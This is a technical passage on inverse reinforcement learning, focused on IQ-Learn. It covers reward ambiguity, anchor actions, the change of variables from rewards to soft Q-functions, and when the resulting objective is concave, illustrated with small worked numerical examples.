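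Estimation error is a separate problem. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a soft Q-function for a new environment from behaviour in an old one, allowing the dynamics, discount factor and regularization to change. It compares a modular estimator with one that couples estimation in the two environments. Both estimators have the same target, but only the modular one retains a direct error term from the old environment.

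### Rewards that depend on the next state

If the reward can also depend on the next state, Q determines only the reward's average over next states, as the closed-bridge example showed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* uses the term S'-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves this average. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one would remain even if an observer could see Q.

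Redistribution is harmless while the transition probabilities stay the same. If they change, the same paper proves that the average reward of every affected state-action pair can take any value. Suppose that the bridge is closed one time in ten and the average reward for attempting it is −1. Rewards of −7 when it is open and +53 when it is closed give this average. If the bridge starts to close two times in ten, the average rises to +5. Other pairs of rewards with the same original average can produce any other new average, because the two rewards only have to satisfy two linear equations, one for each closure rate, and these always have a solution when the rates differ.

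The result doesn't apply to rewards r(s,a), where there is nothing to redistribute. It does apply to the single-transition estimate Q(s,a) − γV(s') when that estimate is used as a reward r(s,a,s'), as Garg and colleagues propose. This reward is lowest when the agent lands in the most valuable state, and its variation with the next state has nothing to do with the expert's preferences. In an environment with new transition probabilities, the average reward is Q(s,a) minus the new γE[V(s')]. Adding the new γE[V(s')] back gives Q(s,a), so the old Q still solves the soft Bellman equation. An agent trained on these rewards would learn the old policy however the transition probabilities had changed. After the road closure, it would still stay at A 75% of the time. Averaging the reward over next states with the old transition probabilities before the transfer avoids this problem, though the free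 number per state remains.

### Restricted classes of rewards

A modeller can reduce the ambiguity by restricting the reward, for example to a function of the state alone, but this excludes some agents. Kang states that the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when c(s) − γE[c(s')] is independent of the action only for constant c. The two-state example meets this condition, but no state-only reward can explain its agent. Equal rewards for both actions at A require c(A) − c(B) = 1.504, while equal rewards at B require c(A) − c(B) = −0.693.

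Restrictions like this are simple to impose on r but awkward on Q. For a state-only reward, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] must be the same for every action. This gives a set of nonlinear equations involving the transition probabilities, which a neural network for Q doesn't automatically satisfy. Instead of imposing these equations, Garg and colleagues change the objective, keeping the expert's state distribution but drawing actions from the learner's current policy. They argue that the best reward in each state is then the same for every action. Their supporting theorem covers an idealized version of the method that solves each subproblem completely before updating the policy.

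A linear family of rewards also loses its linear structure when mapped to Q-functions. In the original two-state example, suppose the reward is w for staying at A and zero otherwise. With w = 0, all four Q-values are 0.693. With w = 2, they are 4.056 and 1.206 at A, and 1.206 and 2.056 at B, with "stay" first in each case. Averaging these two Q-functions and applying T* gives rewards of 1.080, 0.011, 0.011 and 0.080, in the same order. The last three should be zero, so the average of two permitted Q-functions isn't permitted. For a fixed policy, T^π is affine and this problem disappears, but the permitted set still depends on the policy and the transition probabilities.

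If every reward lies between −R and R, then |Q| is at most (R + log |A|)/(1 − γ). Garg and colleagues enforce this bound by applying a tanh function to the output of Q, but a Q-function within the bound can still correspond to rewards far outside [−R, R]. For example, with R = 0.5, ten actions and γ = 0.99, the bound on |Q| is about 280. If an action has a Q-value of 280 and leads to a state where every Q-value is −280, its reward is more than 500.

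Smoothness has a similar problem. A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a function can change between nearby points, but two neighbouring road segments can have similar Q-values and lead to very different places. T* then gives them very different rewards.

### Anchor actions and regularizers

Outside information can supply the missing number in each state. The classic method in economics is to use an anchor action, an action a_s in each state whose reward r_A(s) the observer knows. For example, a customer's option to leave without buying might have a reward of zero. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that knowing these rewards is enough, and Kang gives the proof in the notation of soft Q-functions.

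The softmax gives Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + log π(a_s|s), and the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a_s) = r_A(s) + γE[V(s')]. Setting them equal yields

V(s) = r_A(s) − log π(a_s|s) + γE[V(s')], with s' drawn from P(·|s,a_s).

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, with no log-sum-exp, for an agent that always takes the anchor action. By the usual contraction argument, it has exactly one solution. Adding log π(a|s) to V(s) gives every Q-value, and applying T* to those Q-values gives every reward.

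In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that "move" has reward −0.347 at A and −0.693 at B. The equations become V(A) = 1.040 + 0.5V(B) and V(B) = 0.5V(A). Their solution is V(A) = 1.386 and V(B) = 0.693, which recovers the original Q and all four rewards.

If the observer wrongly assumes that "move" has reward zero in both states, the same method gives 0.868 for staying at A and 0.231 for staying at B. These rewards reproduce the observed policy exactly, but predict a 70% chance of staying at A after the closure instead of 68%. Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, since it is compatible with every policy. This is true if the goal is only to describe behaviour, but if the goal is to find the true reward, the anchor is an assumption that behaviour in a single environment can't test.

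Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Knowing the reward of a single anchor action is the special case where that policy always takes the same action. Assuming that the rewards in each state sum to zero is another special case. The average could also come from a separate dataset that records rewards.

Methods that learn Q directly can also use an anchor. Kang describes a 2025 estimator by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues that combines two losses. The likelihood of the expert's actions determines the differences between Q-values within a state, and a penalty for violating the Bellman equation at the anchor action determines their level. The penalty needs a correction when the data contain only sampled next states.

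IQ-Learn has no anchor and relies on the regularizer ψ instead. Shaping adds (1 − γ)E[c(s₀)] to the average reward of every policy, including the expert's, where s₀ is the starting state. The difference E_ρE[r] − E_ρ[r] in the inverse reinforcement learning objective therefore doesn't change, and neither does the entropy. Only ψ(r) can distinguish between rewards that differ by shaping. Kang does this calculation for the IQ-Learn objective and concludes that the regularizer selects a preferred reward but doesn't identify the expert's.

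A squared penalty selects, from all rewards that give the two-state agent's policy, the one with the smallest average square under the expert's occupancy measure. With the selected reward, the predicted chance of staying at A after the road closes is 70% if every journey starts at A and 75% if every journey starts at B. The agent's policy and true reward are the same in both cases, but the starting state changes how much weight the penalty puts on each state.

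Garg and colleagues prove that a strongly convex regularizer gives the problem a unique solution, and they describe the result as a meaningful reward suitable for inverse reinforcement learning. But the uniqueness comes from the regularizer, so it isn't evidence that the solution is the expert's reward. They also support their claim with high correlations between the episode totals of learned and true rewards on Hopper. These totals are a weak test of the free number in each state, because the shaping terms largely cancel along an episode. Two rewards can therefore have similar totals and still lead to different behaviour when the environment changes.

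## How does the change of variables remove the inner reinforcement learning loop?

The usual method needs an inner loop because L*(r) is a minimum over policies, and finding that minimum for a given reward is a planning problem. Ho and Ermon interpret the nested loop as dual ascent, a standard way of solving constrained problems. The constraints require the learner's occupancy measure to equal the expert's, and the rewards are the Lagrange multipliers for those constraints. The outer loop updates the rewards, and the inner loop finds the best policy for the current rewards. Dual ascent works well when the inner problem is easy, but here the inner problem is reinforcement learning, which is hard.

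If Q is held fixed instead of r, the inner problem becomes easy because its solution is the softmax of Q. One derivation of the resulting objective changes variables from r to Q and then minimizes over policies. A second does these steps in the opposite order and reaches the same formula with fewer assumptions.

### Replacing the reward with Q

Take the regularizer ψ(r) = E_ρE[r − φ(r)], where φ is a concave function. The term E_ρE[r] in the objective then cancels, which leaves

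L(π,r) = E_ρE[φ(r)] − E_ρ[r] − H(π).

The choice φ(x) = x means no penalty at all. Substituting r = T^πQ gives the objective that Garg and colleagues call J:

J(π,Q) = E_ρE[φ(T^πQ)] − E_ρ[T^πQ] − H(π).

For any fixed policy π, T^π maps Q-functions one-to-one onto all rewards, so maximizing J over Q is the same as maximizing L over r. Minimizing over policies differs between the two, because L compares all policies under the same reward, while in J changing the policy at fixed Q also changes T^π and therefore the reward.

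### The telescoping identity

J still contains an average over ρ, the learner's occupancy measure. Computing it directly would mean working out where every candidate policy goes. The last two terms of J can be combined to avoid this:

E_ρ[T^πQ] + H(π) = E_ρ[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − γE[V^π(s')]] = E_ρ[V^π(s) − γE[V^π(s')]].

The second equality holds because the actions in ρ come from π, and the average of Q − log π over those actions is V^π(s) by definition. Now let v_t be the expected value of V^π at step t. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ in ρ, so the average equals

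(1 − γ)[(v_0 − γv_1) + γ(v_1 − γv_2) + γ²(v_2 − γv_3) + …].

Each term after v_0 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only v_0 remains, which proves the telescoping identity:

E_ρ[T^πQ] + H(π) = (1 − γ)E_p0[V^π(s0)].

Both sides measure the reward plus entropy that π collects when the reward is T^πQ. The left side adds it up step by step, and the right side gives the total from the start. Substituting the identity into J gives

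J(π,Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q − γE[V^π(s')])] − (1 − γ)E_p0[V^π(s0)].

J no longer contains the learner's occupancy measure. Its first average is over the expert's state-action pairs and its second is over starting states. Neither distribution depends on π, so the policy affects J only through V^π.

The cancellation works for any bounded function of the state, not only V^π, and for the occupancy measure of any policy. Kang states this general result as the Bellman-flow identity.

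### Minimizing over policies at fixed Q

Write Z(s) for the sum of exp Q(s,·) over actions. The identity for the soft value from the first section then reads

V^π(s) = log Z(s) − KL(π ‖ π_Q) at state s.

Raising V^π(s) lowers the second term of J, −(1 − γ)E_p0[V^π(s0)], if s is a possible starting state. It also lowers the reward of every expert action that can lead to s. If φ is non-decreasing, lower rewards can't increase φ(r), so raising V^π(s) can't increase J. The policy that minimizes J is therefore the one that maximizes V^π, which is the softmax policy π_Q.

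π_Q maximizes V^π in every state at once, so the minimization splits into a separate problem for each state. In ordinary planning, an agent may have to accept a low reward now to reach a better state later. With Q fixed, the later consequences are already included in the score of each action, and the agent only has to choose well among those scores.

At π = π_Q the KL divergence is zero, and V^π(s) becomes V(s) = log Z(s). This gives an objective that depends on Q alone:

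J*(Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E_p0[V(s0)].

### A shorter derivation

The second route starts by minimizing L over policies for a fixed reward. The term E_ρE[φ(r)] doesn't contain π, so the minimization only has to find the policy with the most reward plus entropy. Let V_r be the soft value of that policy. Then

L*(r) = E_ρE[φ(r)] − (1 − γ)E_p0[V_r(s0)].

Finding V_r for a given r requires solving the soft Bellman equation. If we instead choose Q first and set r = T*Q, then Q solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward by the definition of T*, so V_r(s) = log Z(s). Substituting these expressions for r and V_r into L* gives L*(T*Q) = J*(Q).

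T* produces every reward from exactly one Q. The maximum of J* over Q therefore equals the maximum of L* over r, and T* turns any Q that maximizes J* into a reward that maximizes L*. The search never has to solve the planning problem, which is as hard as before, because it starts from a Q and computes the reward for which that Q is the solution.

This derivation places no condition on φ, because the reward stays fixed while π varies. The first derivation needs a non-decreasing φ, because under J a worse policy comes with higher rewards, which can lower J if φ decreases at high rewards.

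In an example with one state, two actions and γ = 0.99, the expert takes the second action one time in a thousand. Let φ(x) = x − x²/4, which rises until x = 2 and then falls. The Q that maximizes J* gives a reward of 0.006 to the common action and −5.568 to the rare one, and J* is −0.017. If Q stays the same but π always takes the rare action, its soft value is 5.577 lower than the softmax policy's, which raises both rewards by 0.99 × 5.577 = 5.521. The common action's reward is then 5.527, where φ is −2.110, and J falls to −2.061. The softmax policy therefore does not minimize J, even at the Q that maximizes J*.

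Garg and colleagues prove their result for non-decreasing φ, then argue in an appendix that a unique saddle point exists for any concave φ. For a fixed policy, the best reward satisfies φ'(r) = ρ/ρ_E, which is never negative, so the best reward always lies where φ is still rising. This reasoning is correct, but only when Q is chosen to suit the policy. When Q is fixed and the policy varies, some policies can push the reward past the peak of φ, as in the example. The saddle point therefore holds only among policies that keep rewards where φ is rising. This doesn't affect the formula for J*, because the second derivation doesn't use J.

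### Checking the formula on the two-state example

Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts at A, the expert follows the softmax policy, and φ(x) = x. The expert stays at A with probability 3/4 and returns from B with probability 1/2. If w is its discounted share of time at A, the flow condition is

w = 0.5 + 0.5(0.75w + 0.5(1 − w)),

which gives w = 6/7, or 0.857. The average reward is then

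| Action | Expert's occupancy | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.643 | 0.405 | 0.261 |
| A, move | 0.214 | −0.347 | −0.074 |
| B, stay | 0.071 | −0.347 | −0.025 |
| B, move | 0.071 | −0.693 | −0.050 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.112 |

The second term of J* is half of V(A) = 1.386, or 0.693. So J* = 0.112 − 0.693 = −0.581.

The original objective L gives the same number, since it equals −H(π_E) when the rival copies the expert. The entropy of the expert's choice is 0.562 at A and 0.693 at B, so H(π_E) = 0.857 · 0.562 + 0.143 · 0.693 = 0.581.

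For other policies, L and J differ. If the policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 and the reward stays at T*Q, L is −0.473. If Q stays fixed instead of the reward, the rewards for actions leading to A rise by 0.072, and J is −0.458. Both values are above −0.581, as they should be if the softmax policy is the minimizer.

When φ(x) = x, J* is the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions under π_Q. Applying the telescoping identity to V and the expert's occupancy measure turns J* into E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)], which equals E_ρE[log π_Q(a|s)]. Kang points out that maximizing J* fits the softmax of Q to the expert's policy.

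Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use this in *Beyond Imitation* to prove that ordinary supervised fine-tuning of a language model on expert text is a special case of IQ-Learn, with γ = 1 and no penalty on rewards. To derive J*, they remove the learner's reward term by assuming that the learner's occupancy equals the expert's, which is true only at the solution. The telescoping identity makes this assumption unnecessary because it holds for every policy and every Q, so J* is the correct objective throughout training.

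The choice of variable matters even when two methods maximize the same likelihood. Kang describes a 2023 method by Zeng and co-authors that also maximizes the log-likelihood of the expert's actions but stores only the reward r. Because the likelihood depends on Q, the method has to solve a soft reinforcement learning problem before each reward update.

### The algorithm for discrete actions

When the number of actions is small enough to sum over, IQ-Learn needs only one function, Q, which can be a table or a neural network:

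1. Start with any Q.
2. Draw a batch of expert transitions (s,a,s') and a batch of starting states.
3. Compute V = log Σ exp Q at the next states and the starting states.
4. Compute the reward Q(s,a) − γV(s') for each transition, apply φ and take the average. Subtract (1 − γ) times the average of V over the starting states.
5. Change Q by a small gradient step that increases the result, and return to step 2.
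6. At the end, take the softmax of Q as the policy and Q(s,a) − γV(s') as the reward.

Averaging step 4 over single observed next states is exact only when transitions are deterministic or φ is linear. Garg and colleagues also replace the starting-state average with one that is more stable in training. They write that the method adds fewer than 15 lines of code to an existing soft Q-learning program.

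The gradient shows why no planning is needed in step 5. With φ(x) = x, the slope of J* with respect to Q(s,a) is

ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_E(s)π_Q(a|s),

where ρ_E(s) is the expert's total weight on state s. The slope of L* has the soft-optimal policy's occupancy, ρ_r(s,a), as its second term instead, and computing that takes an inner loop. Here, the second term needs only the expert's state weights and a softmax of the Q-values at s.

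For a general φ, the slope is

ρ_E(s,a)φ'(r(s,a)) − π_Q(a|s)[(1 − γ)p0(s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a')ρ_E(s',a')φ'(r(s',a'))],

with the sum over all s' and a'. A change to Q(s,a) affects the reward at (s,a) itself and, through V(s), the rewards of the actions that lead directly to s. It doesn't affect any others.

In the two-state example, suppose Q starts at zero everywhere. The softmax policy then chooses each action with probability 1/2, and J* is −0.693. The slope of J* is 0.643 − 0.857 · 0.5 = 0.214 for staying at A and −0.214 for moving. It is zero for both actions at B because the expert also chooses each action there with equal probability. After one gradient step of size 1, the probability of staying at A is 0.606 and J* is −0.621. After ten steps, the probability is 0.747, close to the expert's 0.75.

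The values at A converge to 0.549 and −0.549, while those at B stay at zero. The original values at A were 1.099 and 0, so both recovered values are too low by 0.549. This shift is potential shaping with c(A) = −0.549. The recovered policy is correct, but without a regularizer to choose among shaped rewards, the recovered reward for staying at A is 0.131 instead of 0.405.

Without the inner loop, the 500 outer steps in the earlier illustration require 5 million table-entry updates instead of almost 7 billion. This comparison assumes that both methods need the same number of outer steps, but changing variables also changes the shape of the function that the algorithm maximizes, so the new method may need more steps or fewer.

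The change of variables removes the planning inside each gradient step, along with the separate models for the reward and the policy. The outer loop remains, since the algorithm still improves Q by repeated gradient steps. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn to avoid training a reward model and a policy against each other, which is unstable. Its placement task has deterministic transitions, so subtracting the discounted soft value of the next state from Q gives the reward exactly.

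### The actor-critic version for continuous actions

When actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm or a drone, the sum in log Σ exp Q becomes an integral over all actions, which is usually intractable when Q is a neural network. Sampling an action from the softmax policy is difficult for the same reason.

Garg and colleagues therefore add a second network, an explicit policy π that approximates π_Q. In the language of reinforcement learning, π is the actor and Q is the critic. Sampling actions from π and averaging Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) gives an estimate of V^π(s), so the critic can use J(π,Q) in place of J*(Q). Training alternates between two steps:

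1. Keep π fixed and change Q to increase J(π,Q).
2. Keep Q fixed and change π to increase the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over states in a buffer of past experience.

The second step is the policy update of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Increasing this average moves π towards π_Q, by the KL formula for V^π. *RAPID* (2025), a system for flying drones by camera, uses this kind of policy update with a Q-function learned through the inverse operator, and has no separate reward network.

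An imperfect actor makes J larger than J* when φ is non-decreasing. With φ(x) = x, the excess equals the KL divergence from π to π_Q, averaged over the expert's states. In the two-state example, an actor that chooses each action with probability 1/2 gives J = −0.458, while J* = −0.581, so the excess is 0.857 · 0.144 = 0.123.

This excess can mislead the critic if the actor falls behind. With φ(x) = x and π fixed, J is linear in Q:

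J(π,Q) = E_ρE[Q(s,a)] − E[Q(s,a') − log π(a'|s)],

where the second average takes states from the expert and actions a' from π. Unless π already matches the expert, J has no maximum. In the example, the expert stays at A more often than the actor does, so every unit added to Q(A,stay) raises J by 0.214, without limit. The critic therefore can't train to convergence against a fixed actor. Small alternating steps help, because the actor responds to the higher Q-value by staying more often. A strictly concave φ such as x − x²/4 also limits the growth, at least for actions that appear in the expert's data.

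The continuous-action version therefore needs a policy search again, which uses a second network, the actor, that must be updated as Q changes. This search is simpler than the full inner loop because, at fixed Q, the actor only has to find a good action in each state. It doesn't have to plan ahead or estimate a new value function for a new reward.

The direction of the actor's update also matters because, where φ is decreasing, gradient descent on J can move the policy away from π_Q. ValueDICE, an earlier method that learns a Q-function, updates its policy adversarially in this way. Garg and colleagues instead use the soft actor-critic update, which moves the policy towards π_Q whatever φ is. They conclude that this update converges to the saddle point given enough steps, while the adversarial update has no such guarantee.

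Both derivations also assume that the regularizer doesn't depend on the learner's policy. In their continuous-control experiments, Garg and colleagues penalize squared rewards on the learner's state-action pairs as well as the expert's, because this makes training more stable. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) points out that with this penalty, the softmax of Q no longer exactly solves the inner problem.

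The reason is visible in L. Suppose that the extra penalty is kE_ρ[r²], averaged over the learner's occupancy measure. The inner problem at fixed r becomes

min over π of −E_ρ[r + kr²] − H(π).

The best rival policy is now optimal for the reward r + kr², so it favors state-action pairs where r has a large magnitude, whether positive or negative. The second derivation also fails, because Q = (T*)⁻¹r solves the soft Bellman equation for r rather than r + kr².

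Al-Hafez and colleagues correct the policy update with an additional critic that estimates the policy's future squared rewards. They add k times this estimate to the soft Q-function before updating the actor. In practice, they train a single network to estimate the squared rewards and future entropy together. This network learns from its own Bellman equation, and its target changes whenever the policy or reward changes. The correction therefore reintroduces some of the value estimation that the change of variables removed.

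## Is the problem over Q really concave?

J* is concave in Q if φ never decreases. Garg and colleagues state the result without this condition, but their proof depends on it, and the chi-squared choice they use in experiments, φ(x) = x − x²/4, violates it. When Q is a table, violating the condition makes J* curve upwards in some places, but every local maximum is still a global maximum. When Q is a neural network, J* may also have local maxima that are not global.

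### The proof for a non-decreasing φ

A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points. The proof starts with the soft value. V(s) is the largest value of E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)] over all policies, and for each policy this expression is linear in Q. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so V is convex. T*Q subtracts γ times an average of V from Q, so every reward is a concave function of Q. If Q̄ is the average of Q₁ and Q₂, then at every state and action

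T*Q̄ ≥ ½(T*Q₁ + T*Q₂).

The earlier example of averaging two Q-functions had this pattern: all four rewards came out too high.

Now apply φ to both sides:

φ(T*Q̄) ≥ φ(½(T*Q₁ + T*Q₂)) ≥ ½φ(T*Q₁) + ½φ(T*Q₂).

The first inequality holds because φ is non-decreasing, and the second because φ is concave. Averaging over the expert's data preserves both. The remaining term of J*, −(1 − γ)E_p0[V(s0)], is concave because V is convex, so J* is concave in Q.

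The second derivative of J* shows what happens without the condition on φ. Move Q in a direction d, and let m(s) and Var(s) be the mean and variance of d(s,a) when π_Q chooses the action. The first derivative of V(s) is m(s) and the second is Var(s), so the second derivative of J* is

E_ρE[φ''(r)(d(s,a) − γE[m(s')])² − γφ'(r)E[Var(s')]] − (1 − γ)E_p0[Var(s0)].

The terms with φ'' and p0 are never positive. The term with φ' is positive wherever φ is decreasing, and it can outweigh the other two. Of the six choices of φ that Garg and colleagues tabulate, only the chi-squared choice is decreasing anywhere.

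### A counterexample with the chi-squared penalty

The following example, which isn't in the IQ-Learn paper, includes rewards above 2, where x − x²/4 decreases. It has one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, and the expert chooses each action half the time. If both Q-values equal q, then V = q + log 2 and the reward for each action is r = 0.1q − 0.624.

Raise one Q-value by t and lower the other by t, which is the direction (1,−1). The variance of this direction under an even choice is 1, φ'' is −1/2 and φ'(r) is 1 − r/2. The second derivative of J* is therefore

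−1/2 − γ(1 − r/2) − (1 − γ) = γr/2 − 3/2.

At r = 0 this is −1.5, but at r = 4 it is +0.3. The sign changes at r = 3/γ, about 3.33. The table gives J* at three points on the line through r = 4.

| Q-values | Rewards | J* |
|---|---|---|
| 45.24 and 47.24 | 2.61 and 4.61 | −4.634 |
| 46.24 and 46.24 | 4 and 4 | −4.693 |
| 47.24 and 45.24 | 4.61 and 2.61 | −4.634 |

The middle row is the average of the other two, and J* is lower there than at either end. So J* isn't concave, or even quasi-concave, which would only require the middle value to be at least the smaller of the two end values.

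With a weaker penalty, concavity still fails, but at a larger r. The function φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) peaks at x = 2α, and in this example the second derivative becomes positive once r exceeds (2α + 1)/γ.

### The feasible region

Garg and colleagues handle the case where φ decreases using the condition from the previous section, φ'(r) = ρ/ρ_E, which means the best reward for a fixed policy cannot lie beyond the peak of φ. They define a feasible region of policies and Q-functions whose rewards all lie where φ is rising, and show that it contains the best Q for every policy. In the example, J* reaches its maximum of −0.693 well inside this region, at Q-values of 6.24, where both rewards are zero.

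Their argument locates the optimum, but it doesn't show that J* is concave. They also call the region convex, which is true for each fixed policy because T^π is affine. In J*, however, the policy changes with Q, and the set of Q-functions with T*Q ≤ 2 everywhere isn't convex. In the same example, Q-values of 26.24 and 26.24 give rewards of 2 and 2, and Q-values of 20.16 and 16.16 give rewards of 2 and −2. Both points are in the region, but their average, 23.20 and 21.20, is outside it because it gives rewards of 2.21 and 0.21. The algorithm also has nothing to keep Q inside the region during training.

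Keeping φ(x) at its peak value of 1 for all x above 2 would fix this. The capped function is concave and non-decreasing, so J* becomes concave everywhere. If the expert visits every state-action pair, the maximum doesn't move. The softmax policy also visits every pair, so φ'(r) = ρ/ρ_E is strictly positive at the optimum and every reward there is below 2, where the two versions of φ are identical. The chi-squared formula also gives the capped function if the ratio ρ/ρ_E can't be negative.

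### Why a table has no false maxima

Even without the cap, gradient ascent on a table of Q-values can't get stuck at a false peak. The reason is that J*(Q) = L*(T*Q), and L* is concave in the reward for any concave φ, increasing or not. By the chain rule,

∇J*(Q) = (I − γP^π)ᵀ ∇L*(r), with π = π_Q and r = T*Q.

The matrix I − γP^π is the Jacobian of T*, because the derivative of V(s') with respect to Q(s',a') is π_Q(a'|s'). It also appeared in the proof for the fixed-policy operator, and it is invertible for every policy. So if ∇J* is zero, ∇L* must be zero too. A concave function has a global maximum wherever its gradient is zero, so every stationary point of J* is a global maximum.

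Optimization theorists call this property hidden convexity, or hidden concavity for a maximization. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) proves the general version the same way, using the invertible Jacobian. The definition in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) requires the map to be invertible and its image to be a convex set. T* meets both requirements because it maps exactly one Q-function to each reward. Geometrically, a straight line from the current reward to the best one corresponds to a curved path through Q-functions, and J* rises all along that path.

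In the counterexample, when both Q-values are 46.24, the gradient is −0.1 for each action, so the point isn't stationary and gradient ascent lowers both values. A small difference between them would grow at first and shrink only after the rewards fell below about 3.33. With small enough steps, gradient ascent would still end at the global maximum.

The change of variables does make some slopes gentler. At the same point, the gradient of L* is −1 for each reward, ten times the gradient of J*. In general, the sum of the absolute entries of ∇L* can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times that of ∇J*. With γ = 0.99, a gradient that looks negligible in Q could be 100 times as large in the reward.

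This affects how many steps the outer loop needs. At the maximum in the example, the second derivative in the direction (1,−1) is −1.5 for both L* and J*. In the direction (1,1), which raises both entries equally, it is −0.5 for L* but only −0.005 for J*. With a step size of 4/3, which suits the steeper direction, gradient ascent on the reward halves an error in the overall level in two steps, while gradient ascent on Q takes about 208. The policy doesn't depend on this level, so it converges quickly in both cases, but the recovered reward converges slowly with gradient ascent on Q.

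### What a neural network changes

The algorithm adjusts the weights θ of a neural network that computes Q, instead of adjusting the Q-values directly. If Q is linear in θ, an objective that is concave in Q is also concave in θ, because averaging two sets of weights averages their Q-functions. The objective is generally not concave in the weights of a nonlinear network.

Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, φ(x) = x, and the model has a single weight θ that sets the difference between the two Q-values to θ³ − 3θ. The expert chooses the first action 95% of the time, which is log-odds of 3. J* is concave in Q but not in θ. It has its global maximum at θ ≈ 2.10, where the difference is 3, and a local maximum at θ = −1, where the difference is 2 and the policy chooses the first action only 88% of the time. Gradient ascent from θ = −1.5 would stop at the local maximum.

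The stationary-point argument also fails because it requires every Q-value to be free to vary independently. Let D be the Jacobian of the Q-values with respect to the weights. The algorithm follows the gradient Dᵀ∇J*(Q), which can be zero when ∇J*(Q) isn't. This is always possible if the model has fewer weights than there are state-action pairs.

Even a linear model can then give the wrong policy if φ decreases. In the chi-squared counterexample, suppose the model fixes the average of the two Q-values at 46.24 and learns only t. At t = 0 the policy matches the expert, but the objective has a local minimum there. Its maxima are at t ≈ ±0.95, where the policy chooses one of the actions 87% of the time. Fixing the average is artificial, but any network that shares weights between states makes their Q-values depend on each other.

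Kang describes conditions that would rule out false stationary points for the related estimator that adds a Bellman penalty at an anchor action to the likelihood. Its objective is generally non-convex in the weights, so the convergence proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current and best objective values. The inequality carries over from Q-values to weights if DDᵀ stays far from singular at the data points. For a linear model, this means the data points have linearly independent features. For neural networks, Kang gives a result for very wide networks whose behaviour stays close to its starting point during training.

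An invertible DDᵀ would also fix the stationary-point argument for J*, because Dᵀ∇J* could then be zero only if ∇J* were zero. But D would have to cover every state-action pair that appears in J*, including all the actions at the next states and starting states.

The objective can also depend on the Q-values through a network. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) extend IQ-Learn to teams of agents in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*. Each agent has its own Q-function, and mixing networks combine the agents' rewards and soft values into joint ones. They minimize a loss and prove that it is convex in the agents' Q-values if the mixing networks are convex and non-decreasing. Two-layer networks with non-negative weights and suitable activation functions meet this condition. Monotonicity has the same role here as it does for φ. The theorem treats the agents'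 Q-values as free numbers, so it doesn't establish convexity in the weights of the networks that produce them.

### SPRINQL and its lower bound

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, ran into the monotonicity problem with a different penalty. Their method learns from a few expert demonstrations and many from less skilled demonstrators. It first uses the ranking of the demonstrators to estimate a reference reward r̄(s,a), and then penalizes α(r − r̄)², averaged over a weighted mixture of all the demonstrations. This corresponds to

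φ(r) = r − α(r − r̄)²,

which rises until r = r̄ + 1/(2α) and then falls.

Hoang and colleagues substitute r = T^πQ before minimizing over policies. They prove that the resulting objective is concave in Q but not convex in π, and that the softmax policy may not minimize it. As with the decreasing φ described earlier, this happens because a worse policy comes with higher rewards at fixed Q. If the reward under the softmax policy is already above r̄ and α is large, the extra penalty outweighs the other terms, so the worse policy has the lower objective.

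Their solution is to maximize a lower bound instead. Write W for γE[V^π(s')]; the paper leaves γ out of this step. The squared penalty expands to

(Q − r̄ − W)² = (Q − r̄)² + W² + 2(r̄ − Q)W.

They replace r̄ − Q in the last term by max(r̄ − Q, 0). If W ≥ 0, the new penalty is at least as large as the old one, so the new objective is a lower bound. The new penalty also increases with W, so the softmax policy minimizes the objective again and log Σ exp Q can replace V^π. The bound is concave because the new penalty equals

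(max(r̄ − Q, 0) + W)² + max(Q − r̄, 0)²,

and the square of a non-negative convex function is convex.

These results require Q ≥ 0, which Hoang and colleagues consider a mild assumption because rewards are typically non-negative. But in their robot-arm tasks, the reward is −1 for every step until the robot finishes. Their robot-control benchmarks also have continuous actions, for which a probability density can exceed 1 and have a positive logarithm, so W can be negative even if Q isn't.

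The bound is exact if Q ≤ r̄ everywhere. This condition is demanding because r = Q − W, so every reward must be at least W below the reference. If the reward equals the reference, the true penalty is zero but the bound's penalty is 2αW². In the one-state example with r̄ = 0 and α = 1, the best Q-values are 6.24, where the true penalty is zero and the bound's penalty is 77.8. The bound has its maximum at Q = 0 instead, where both rewards are −0.62. Here the bound penalizes large Q-values more than distance from the reference reward.

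Substituting r = T*Q directly, as in the shorter derivation of J*, avoids the problem with the policy. The resulting objective is J* with the first average taken over the mixture of demonstrations, and the softmax policy is exactly optimal for every Q, whatever r̄ is. When Q ≥ 0 and there are finitely many actions, the SPRINQL bound never exceeds this objective. In the tabular case, every stationary point of the objective is a global maximum, and capping φ at its peak would make the objective concave whatever the sign of Q.

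### Concave in Q, but not in the reward

Concavity depends on the choice of variable even for a standard objective such as the likelihood. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, the max-min objective is concave in the reward under any dynamics. (They minimize its negative, which is convex.) The likelihood of the demonstrations is also concave in the reward if transitions are deterministic, but it may not be if they are stochastic.

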